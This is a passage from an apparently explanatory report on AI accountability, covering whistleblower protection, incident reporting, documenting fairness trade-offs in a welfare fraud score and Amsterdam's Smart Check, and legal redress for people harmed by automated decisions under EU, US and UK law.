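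California has similar protection, and FindLaw gives nearly the same definition of a covered employee. New York's original bill protected employees, but the legislature dropped that protection from the final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

California and Illinois also require large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and to update them every month on the investigation and what the company has done. Officers and directors see the reports at least every quarter, except any that accuse them. The public, by contrast, gets one anonymised summary of incidents a year.

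On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). It denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, but gave no more specific reason.

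The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

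The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to punish someone who shares security details carelessly, even with an evaluator it has invited. It could also use a vague rule on sensitive information to get rid of employees who tell evaluators too much. An independent tribunal could compare the messages with the rule and with how OpenAI treated others who broke it. Without such a hearing, OpenAI's employees and critics have to choose between two accounts, and employees may say less either way.

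The new laws also probably wouldn't cover a case like this. The Illinois law doesn't take effect until January 2027, and it doesn't include outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. Neither side's account establishes that the researchers were reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of law. But employees can be very important to an audit without meeting either condition, because evaluators often learn which records to request by talking to them. Lawmakers who want honest audits could extend protection to reports made to approved auditors.

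### After the report arrives

A report only gives information to a forum, which is the first of Bovens's three stages. Whether the company then has to answer questions and face consequences depends on who receives the report. Article 73 gives the market surveillance authority seven days to take appropriate measures. The authority can demand documents, order corrections or take a product off the market, so the software company could have to explain its income rule.

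The three American state laws require less. State agencies must review developers' reports, but they do not have to investigate, reply or order a company to change anything. Arnold and Llerena argue that when a report stays with an agency that has limited authority, it brings most of the burdens of reporting and few of the benefits. They want agencies to be able to investigate and to share reports with those who can act on them, including the federal government when national security is at stake.

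*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency, which would then help them revise their safety and security procedures. This would connect reports to changes in conduct. However, the proposal covers incidents that occur after a model is deployed, so it might not have covered a break-in that happened during an internal test.

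A report can still be useful if its recipient does nothing. If the software company had told an authority about the back-payment error in January, the tribunal in August would know the company had been aware of it for months. Other people may also act on a public disclosure. After the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI and served a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Members of Congress who had only asked OpenAI for records got very little. On 16 November Bonta sued the company, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

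## Trade-off reporting: recording how conflicts between requirements were settled

Most incident reports concern unintended harm, but an organisation can also cause harm through a deliberate choice between two requirements it couldn't both satisfy. For example, a welfare office that looks for fraud will investigate some innocent people, and how many depends partly on how much fraud it is willing to miss. The expert group's 2019 guidelines, whose wording PANELFIT reproduces, ask organisations to document such choices, keep them under review and not go ahead if no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

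Only that last rule can stop a project, and the guidelines leave the organisation to decide what is acceptable. The pilot version of the group's checklist had a heading for documenting trade-offs, quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, but the group removed it from the final version.

Organisations need a written record of how they settled a trade-off even if they have tested the system. NIST points out that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but not how to settle it. The choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to make it transparently and in a way they can justify.

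### A fraud score applied to two groups

Suppose the welfare office buys software that gives each claimant a fraud score, and investigates everyone above a threshold. It tests the score on two groups of 1,000 claimants each, with 300 people committing fraud in the first group and 100 in the second. The score looks even-handed because in both groups it flags 60% of the people committing fraud, and 60% of the people it flags are committing fraud (its precision).

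In the first group, the score catches 180 of the 300 fraudsters. They make up 60% of the people flagged, so the score flags 300 people, 120 of whom are innocent. In the second group, it flags 100 people, of whom 60 are fraudsters and 40 are innocent. The first group has 700 innocent people and the second has 900, so the score flags 17.1% of innocent people in the first group and 4.4% in the second. An innocent claimant in the first group is therefore almost four times as likely to face an investigation as one in the second.

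This gap doesn't require a programming error or a prejudiced programmer. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects the figures. If *p* is the share of a group that commits fraud, then:

share of innocent people flagged = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of fraud caught

Precision and the share of fraud caught are the same in both groups, and together they contribute a factor of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.4. Only *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) differs. It is 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, in the first group and 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, in the second. Multiplying each by 0.4 gives 17.1% and 4.4%.

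If better software raised the score's precision to 90% in both groups, it would flag only 2.9% and 0.7% of innocent people, but the first rate would still be almost four times the second. As long as precision and the share of fraud caught are equal across the groups, this ratio depends only on their fraud rates. The two rates would then match only if the groups had the same fraud rate or, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes, if the tool never flagged an innocent person.

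Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. These findings are compatible because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool whose ratings were equally reliable had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

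Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition was that a score of 30% should mean a 30% chance in either group. The other two were that guilty people should have the same average score in both groups, and that innocent people should too. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of guilt, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof also applies to human decision-makers, so the office couldn't escape the conflict by going back to caseworkers. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately did not recommend which condition to give up.

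The mathematics also assumes that the true fraud rates are known, but a real office knows only about the fraud it has found. If it has investigated the first group more aggressively for years, some of the difference between 30% and 10% may come from those investigations.

Strictly speaking, this is a conflict between two measures of fairness, while the guidelines refer to tensions between requirements. In practice it involves other requirements too. To measure the gap, the office needs to know which group each claimant belongs to, which affects privacy, and closing the gap may make the score less accurate.

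### Comparing the options

Suppose further tests show what a stricter threshold would do. In the first group it would catch 90 fraudsters and wrongly flag 31 people. In the second it would catch 30 and wrongly flag 10. The office could then compare five options:

| Option | Fraud cases caught | Innocent people investigated | Share of innocent people, first group | Share of innocent people, second group |
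|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold for everyone | 240 | 160 | 17.1% | 4.4% |
| Stricter threshold for the first group only | 150 | 71 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Stricter threshold for everyone | 120 | 41 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| 400 people chosen at random | 80 | 320 | 20% | 20% |
| Caseworkers choose, as now | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Using the stricter threshold only for the first group closes the gap, but people with the same score would be treated differently depending on their group, which could be unlawful if the groups differ by ethnicity. Random selection treats everyone equally but investigates more innocent people than the other options. The office could also combine a score with chance, investigating or sparing some people by lot. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a score whose probabilities are accurate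 for each group can equalise only one kind of error, and that doing so works no better than randomising some of its predictions.

Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, compare five ways of making such a choice:

- *Let one value dominate.* If catching fraud comes first, the office keeps the original threshold. This takes little effort, and Sanderson and colleagues associate it with ethics washing.
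- *Accept an infringement and soften it.* The office might keep the original threshold but have a caseworker check the existing file before anyone contacts the claimant.
- *Map the design.* Developers draw each possible model and data source with its effects. In an example about bank logins, adding face images to voice recordings raises accuracy by 10% but costs privacy.
- *Rank the options by a weighted score.* The office decides how much each consideration counts and adds up the results.
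- *Apply conditions from medical ethics.* Overriding a value needs a stronger justification than keeping it, a realistic chance of success and no morally better alternative. The office must also infringe the value as little as possible, minimise the harm and treat those affected impartially.

The weighted score depends on how many points the office deducts for each wrongful investigation, and the office can't determine the right deduction from the test data. The score is probably still the most tempting option, because it produces a number. Suppose the office gives one point for each fraud case caught. If it deducts half a point for each wrongful investigation, the original threshold scores highest, with 160 points. If it deducts two points, the stricter threshold for everyone scores highest, with 38. Neither total takes account of how the wrongful investigations are distributed across the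 groups.

The conditions from medical ethics are more useful for a record because they require the office to list alternatives, but they still leave a lot to judgement. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that two teams might settle the same conflict differently, one by maximising the total benefit and the other by protecting the worst-off. They don't think any of the five methods suits every organisation, but they want developers to look for conflicts at the start of a project and document the reasons for each decision.

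### A model record

A trade-off record for the fraud score might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | With equal precision and an equal share of fraud caught, innocent people in the first group are almost four times as likely to face investigation. |
| Options and figures | The five options above, with the software version, the test data and the source of the fraud rates. |
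| Choice | The stricter threshold for everyone, as a six-month trial. |
| Decision-maker | The head of the welfare office, by name, on 1 March 2027. |
| Reasons | This cuts wrongful investigations from 160 to 41 and treats people with equal scores alike. The office accepts that it will catch 120 fewer fraud cases than with the original threshold. |
| Remaining harm | The office expects to investigate 4.4% of innocent people in the first group and 1.1% in the second. |
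| Dissent | The fraud team preferred the original threshold. The claimants' council opposed any score because a gap between the groups would remain. |
| Checks during the trial | Caseworkers examine a random sample of unflagged claims, and the office measures their own error rates. |
| Stopping condition | The trial ends if the office investigates more than 5% of innocent people in either group. |
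| Review | The city council examines the results on 1 September 2027. |

A reader could reasonably disagree with this choice, but a councillor could still learn from the record what the office knew and which alternatives it rejected. The stopping condition would also make it harder for the office to redefine success in August.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced a similar conflict with Smart Check, an algorithm the city began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that more than half of the city's existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It trained the algorithm on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about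 each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age.

The city also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures showing that the original model was biased against foreigners by one measure and against Dutch people by another. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it flagged 43.9% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.9% of those with it. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong 39.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for other applicants.

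The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the algorithm wrongly flagged. Its documents also recorded why it rejected a requirement that flags be equally reliable for each group: it thought this focused too narrowly on efficiency.

When the city first tried the algorithm on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. Developers removed most of that gap by giving some training cases more weight. Lighthouse Reports later found that this reweighting had widened a different gap, between full-time parents and other applicants. The city hadn't looked at parenthood in its bias analysis, so no trade-off record it wrote at the time could have included this effect.

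In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, told the city to stop the project. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables, including age, and continued. It told the elected city council about the project in March 2023, the month it had planned to start the pilot.

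The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reversed. The algorithm was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Reports of its accuracy differ. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

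In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination, a condition it had set. City councillors asked for a technical briefing on the evaluation and endorsed the decision the following April. This illustrates the guidelines' rule against going ahead without an acceptable trade-off, and suggests a condition set in advance can end a project that has already cost about €500,000. But the condition may not have been decisive. A scandal over child-care benefits had brought down the national government in 2021, and Groot Wassink told councillors that other parties would rightly have criticised a biased pilot.

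The city kept less complete records of what came next. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, described the cancellation as "a bit like no decision". By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers. Cancelling Smart Check may still have been right, but it was also a trade-off, and nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias as systematically as the algorithm's.

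### What organisations publish

The public register contains little of this history. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the algorithm as out of use. Under "Considerations", however, it still lists only advantages: more equal treatment, better selection and fewer unnecessary investigations. It gives no reason for the cancellation and doesn't mention the Participation Council's advice or the fairness measure that the city rejected. The journalists learned of these because they asked for the documents and the city, unusually, handed them over at once.

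The entry also names three impact assessments, which are a more natural place to record rejected options. Under the GDPR, a data protection impact assessment has to address whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which is hard to do without considering less intrusive alternatives. But the organisation doesn't have to publish the assessment and might not act on it. A review found that the municipality of Utrecht applied its internal guidelines on algorithms inconsistently and mostly failed to follow up or monitor the risks, according to Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025). The city council received only general information. The review recommended making the municipality's ethics assessments less optional.

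Questionnaires are easier to fill in but less informative. Lee and colleagues warn that their own yes-or-no questions could encourage a "checkbox mentality" unless the answers come with evidence.

Developers often publish a model card, a short description of a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. The usual headings don't cover other designs the developer considered. The longer system cards for frontier models describe safety tests and safeguards, and sometimes explain why the company thought a release was acceptable. But readers usually can't compare the company's choice with the options it turned down, or find out who inside the company disagreed.

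The EU AI Act goes further, requiring in Annex IV that the technical documentation for a high-risk system cover the main design choices and any trade-offs the provider made in meeting the Act's technical requirements. But this duty falls on the provider, so the software company's file might not include the welfare office's choice of threshold. Claimants also have no general right to read the file.

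Some teams bring in outsiders to look for conflicts before anyone uses a system. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts in medicine, law, ethics and computing examined a Korean tool that explains people's genetic risk of diabetes. Each group recorded "issues and tensions" and matched them to the seven requirements. This seems a good way to find conflicts that developers would miss, but the list becomes a trade-off record only once someone decides what to do about the tensions.

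### Justification after the fact

People may write these records to defend decisions they have already made. A manager who wants to keep the original threshold can find a theory that supports it, list two obviously bad alternatives and present this as a balanced assessment. Sanderson and colleagues' methods don't prevent this, because whoever chooses the weights can often determine which option scores highest.

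It helps if the record is dated and includes stopping conditions. If the office has to sign the record before it sees the trial results, it can't choose a flattering measure afterwards. The office should also keep the data and code behind the figures. When Amsterdam reran its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, even though the project was unusually well documented.

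These precautions don't fully answer a deeper version of the objection, which is that a careful record can make a bad project look legitimate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, thought the city had used every tool that supporters of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all. The best reply is to list not using the system as an option and to let someone outside the project team reject the system. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. A record that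 compares only thresholds would leave that option out.

### Legal exposure

Organisations may also fear that a frank record will be used against them. A claimant's lawyer would learn from the model record that the head of the office expected to investigate 41 innocent people and knew that most of them would come from one group. A cautious legal department might prefer vaguer wording, or no record.

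This fear is reasonable, but a record can also help the office. In EU law, an organisation can often defend a practice that indirectly disadvantages a group by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. An honest comparison of alternatives is useful evidence for this defence, while an office that never considered any would have to invent its reasons in court. The record is also meant to expose the office to some challenge, since an account that can never be used against its author is closer to publicity than to accountability.

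The more serious danger is that organisations will avoid testing their systems for problems. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias, so neither had an awkward figure to disclose. If only organisations that test their systems face criticism, voluntary trade-off reporting will put the careful ones at a disadvantage. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by making the tests compulsory as well, or by letting courts treat a missing record as evidence against the organisation.

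### Whether another requirement could cover it

Other requirements could cover much of this duty. The conflict between two measures of fairness could go under fairness. The documentation could go under transparency, and Sanderson and colleagues introduce justification and documentation as part of explicability and transparency. The stopping condition could go under human oversight, which includes the power to decide whether to use a system at all.

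A conflict between two requirements is harder to assign to one heading. When fairness and privacy staff disagree about recording ethnicity, putting the decision under either heading would favour one side, and transparency would only oblige the office to publish the result. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) catalogues ten such interactions but leaves out accountability, partly because it is hard to quantify and partly because it is closely associated with transparency. That makes sense for a study of measurable properties, but it means the catalogue doesn't cover the person who has to choose between them.

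The distinct part of the duty is fairly small, since it only requires a named person to answer for the choice between requirements to somebody who can reject it. Amsterdam's alderman did this under the ordinary rules of city government, without needing a list of AI requirements, when councillors examined the decision to cancel Smart Check. A private company that buys a similar scoring system has no city council to question it, and its trade-off record may never reach anyone who can overrule the choice.

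## Redress: what a person wronged by an AI decision can do

A trade-off record can explain why an office accepted a certain number of errors, but it doesn't put anything right for the people those errors affect. The claimant whose back payment the welfare office's software miscounted in March has to get through six steps to get a full remedy:

1. Learn that software played a part in the decision.
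2. Get reasons specific enough to show what went wrong.
3. Reach someone with the power to change the decision.
4. Have that person correct it and pay the missing benefit.
5. Get compensation for what the delay cost her, such as late fees or a lost flat.
6. Have the office fix the fault, so that other claimants get their money too.

If one step fails, the later ones usually fail too. If the refusal letter says only that her income is too high, she may assume that she misunderstood the rules and never appeal. If she appeals to a caseworker who can only re-enter the claim, the software will refuse it again.

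The process as a whole can also work badly even when most people get past each step. If 1,000 people are wrongly refused and 80% of those who reach each of the first five steps get past it, only about 328 will get a full remedy (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The sixth step can help even people who never got past the first, because an office that finds the faulty income rule can search its own files for everyone the rule affected.

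### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide suitable safeguards. A welfare claimant's rights may therefore depend on the safeguards in their country's benefits law.

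The word "solely" seems to let organisations easily avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process or leaving the final decision to another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute of this kind in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A German lender had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

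A German court noticed that a person refused credit because of a score could be left with nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender didn't know how the score was calculated, and the agency that calculated it said it hadn't made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court of Justice's first chance to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

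A claimant could use the ruling against a welfare office whose caseworkers approve nearly everything the software recommends. The case would be harder if caseworkers overruled the software one time in five, because the Court gave no figure for how closely people must follow a score for Article 22 to apply. The woman in the German case complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and it took more than five years to establish that the article covered scores like hers.

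### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The next major ruling concerned what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019. When the customer tried to have that judgment enforced, the City of Vienna refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since losing.

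The information she received also appeared to be wrong. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it suggested that her credit was very good, although her actual profile had led to the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check the result, she needed her data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

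In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the ruling, handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

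This would let the housing benefit claimant see the mistake at once. The office could write: "We counted an income of €2,900. Without the back payment of €1,700 we would have counted €1,200 and accepted your claim." But a short explanation is easier to get wrong and harder to check, which worried the Vienna court. The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem by ruling that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

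The Court of Justice also linked access to the later steps of redress, since people need the information to correct their data, contest the decision or claim compensation. But more than five years after she first won, the customer had a clearer right to an explanation and still did not have a phone contract. The Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

### What Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act add

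The AI Act helps mainly with the first two steps. Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* stresses that the deployer, not the provider, owes this explanation, even though the provider often holds the better evidence.

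Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a person made with the system's help, so an office couldn't avoid it by having a caseworker sign every refusal. But the person affected must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The start date of Article 86 of the AI Act is confusing. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, and only certain sections on high-risk systems were postponed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 isn't in those sections, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are. An office could argue that until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system to explain. A claimant who wants reasons now would do better to rely on the GDPR or on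 ordinary administrative law.

Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account when it supervises products, but it doesn't have to decide whether this claimant should have received her benefit, and it normally has no power to award it. The European Parliament's 2023 version would also have let people challenge the authority's decision on their complaint in court, but the final Act omitted that right. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that in the summer of 2026 several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities that were supposed to supervise AI systems.

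Under the Act, a claimant can learn that software was involved and roughly what it did, and she can alert a regulator. She has to seek correction and compensation under other laws.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to make accessible and effective remedies available when AI leads to human rights violations. Under Article 14, people must have enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially influenced and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. The convention binds states that ratify it, not companies. It creates no special court for AI claims and leaves each state to decide how to provide the remedies.

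### A reviewer who can say yes

A right to human intervention does little to help if the human can't change the decision. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will let people opt out of businesses' automated decisions about such things as loans, housing, jobs and health care. A business can usually refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output and consider what the person sends in.

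This describes a useful appeal better than the GDPR does. But the regulations cover only businesses, so they don't help someone refused by a city's welfare office. They also apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, which gives companies a reason to keep a person nominally in charge. If a business ignores an appeal, the person can't sue under these rules and has to rely on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act.

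In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) found that the use of AI endangers people's right to an effective remedy, because organisations reveal too little about how they use AI in decisions and people lack effective ways to challenge the results. The committee added that having a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself amount to meaningful human involvement. In its full report, it also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have less money and are less able to prevent harm.

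The committee based these findings on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. That is good evidence that the legal routes are hard to use, but it doesn't show how many people have tried them and failed.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee wants organisations to state when they use AI for decisions with significant effects, and to explain fully and clearly what they use it for. The committee also wants a single regulator to be the main contact for people with concerns. People would then know more easily where to complain, but the regulator could do little for an individual without the power to reverse decisions, or at least to send them back.

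### What appeal figures can show

Social media provides the largest set of figures on appeals against decisions that software often makes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user whose post a platform has removed can complain to the platform, which must not decide the complaint using software alone. The user can also go to an independent dispute settlement body certified by a national regulator. This costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses.

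According to the European Commission, users appealed about 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms over roughly two years, and the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These figures suggest appeals are worth having, since a platform that reverses nearly 50 million of its own decisions must have made many mistakes or often changed its mind. They don't show that 30% or 52% of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Some reversals also have little to do with the post. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, finds for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the disputed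 material.

The difference in scale between the two routes matters more than the difference in success rates. Very few users reach an independent body, and those who win there may still not get their post back, because the body's decisions don't bind the platform. Similarly, a welfare tribunal that found for 45 of 60 claimants would have a 75% success rate, but if 1,000 people had been wrongly refused, it would have helped few of them.

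### Paying for the harm

Correcting the refusal gets the claimant her benefit but doesn't compensate her for the five months she went without it. Article 82 of the GDPR gives her a right to compensation if a breach of the regulation caused her damage, including distress. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that people seeking compensation must prove actual damage as well as the breach, though the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. She might argue that the office breached the accuracy principle by recording a single payment as monthly income. The office could reply that it recorded the payment correctly and that its mistake was in applying benefits law, which isn't a data protection matter.

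In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people whose claims depended on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. This presumption would have helped a rejected job applicant who could show that the employer ignored the software's instructions, but not how this changed her score. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

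The new Product Liability Directive survived. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove fault, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Three of its rules make this easier when the evidence sits with the company:

- *Disclosure.* If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
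- *Presumed defect.* The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- *Excessive difficulty.* If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

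The company can rebut each presumption. These rules could be very useful to someone injured by a faulty medical AI system. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss, which are the most common results of a bad decision about a loan, a job or a benefit. The housing benefit claimant could use it only if, for example, losing her home had caused a diagnosed depression. She might then get the software company's test report from January, but she couldn't use the directive to claim the missing rent.

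With the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, claims for these other losses depend mostly on national law and on whether the claimant can prove fault. This seems to be the biggest gap in EU law on redress for AI decisions, because the strongest new evidence rules apply to the kinds of harm that such decisions cause least often.

American proposals also concentrate on the developer. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. More recently, a House Democrat floated draft legislation to make it easier to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic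 risks. Suing the developer helps less when an employer or public office misuses a product that works as described than when the product itself is faulty.

### Two benefit scandals

Two of the worst failures of redress so far involved people who had a right of appeal. The Dutch tax authority demanded that parents repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Australia's Robodebt scheme told people on benefits that they had been overpaid.

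| | Dutch childcare benefits | Australia's Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | More than 40,000 parents whom the government had recognised as victims by 2025 | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts |
| Early finding against the practice | National Ombudsman, August 2017 | Tribunal decision, March 2017 |
| Change of practice | October 2019, when the highest administrative court changed its reading of the law | November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaged income alone |
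| Repayment | A flat €30,000 from early 2021, with individual assessments continuing for years | Refunds of A$721 million announced in May 2020 |
| Steps that failed | Reasons and correction | Reasons and fixing the fault for others |

Robodebt used simple averaging, not AI in the modern sense. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The software would spread the A$26,000 over the whole year and count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. It would then calculate a debt unless the person disproved that income, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

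People who appealed could win. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, decided that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients and their lawyers couldn't easily find out that the argument had worked. The first four steps had succeeded for one person, but the government kept using the same calculation on others for more than two and a half years.

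Dutch parents could appeal when the tax authority demanded their childcare benefit back, but many lost. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that foreign nationality could raise the score and that the system gave officials no reason for flagging someone. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages of blacked-out text. If a parent couldn't prove they had paid their own small share of the childcare bill, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

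The model's role is easily overstated. Some of the best-known cases began when a fraud team investigated a childminding agency, and the repayment rule caused much of the harm regardless of how officials selected a family. This makes the episode more useful as evidence about redress, because the parents could appeal to a body with full power to reverse the decisions, and for years it applied a rule under which they lost. A right of appeal therefore can't correct an injustice that the appeal body treats as law, no matter how well the software's output is explained.

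### Redress by design

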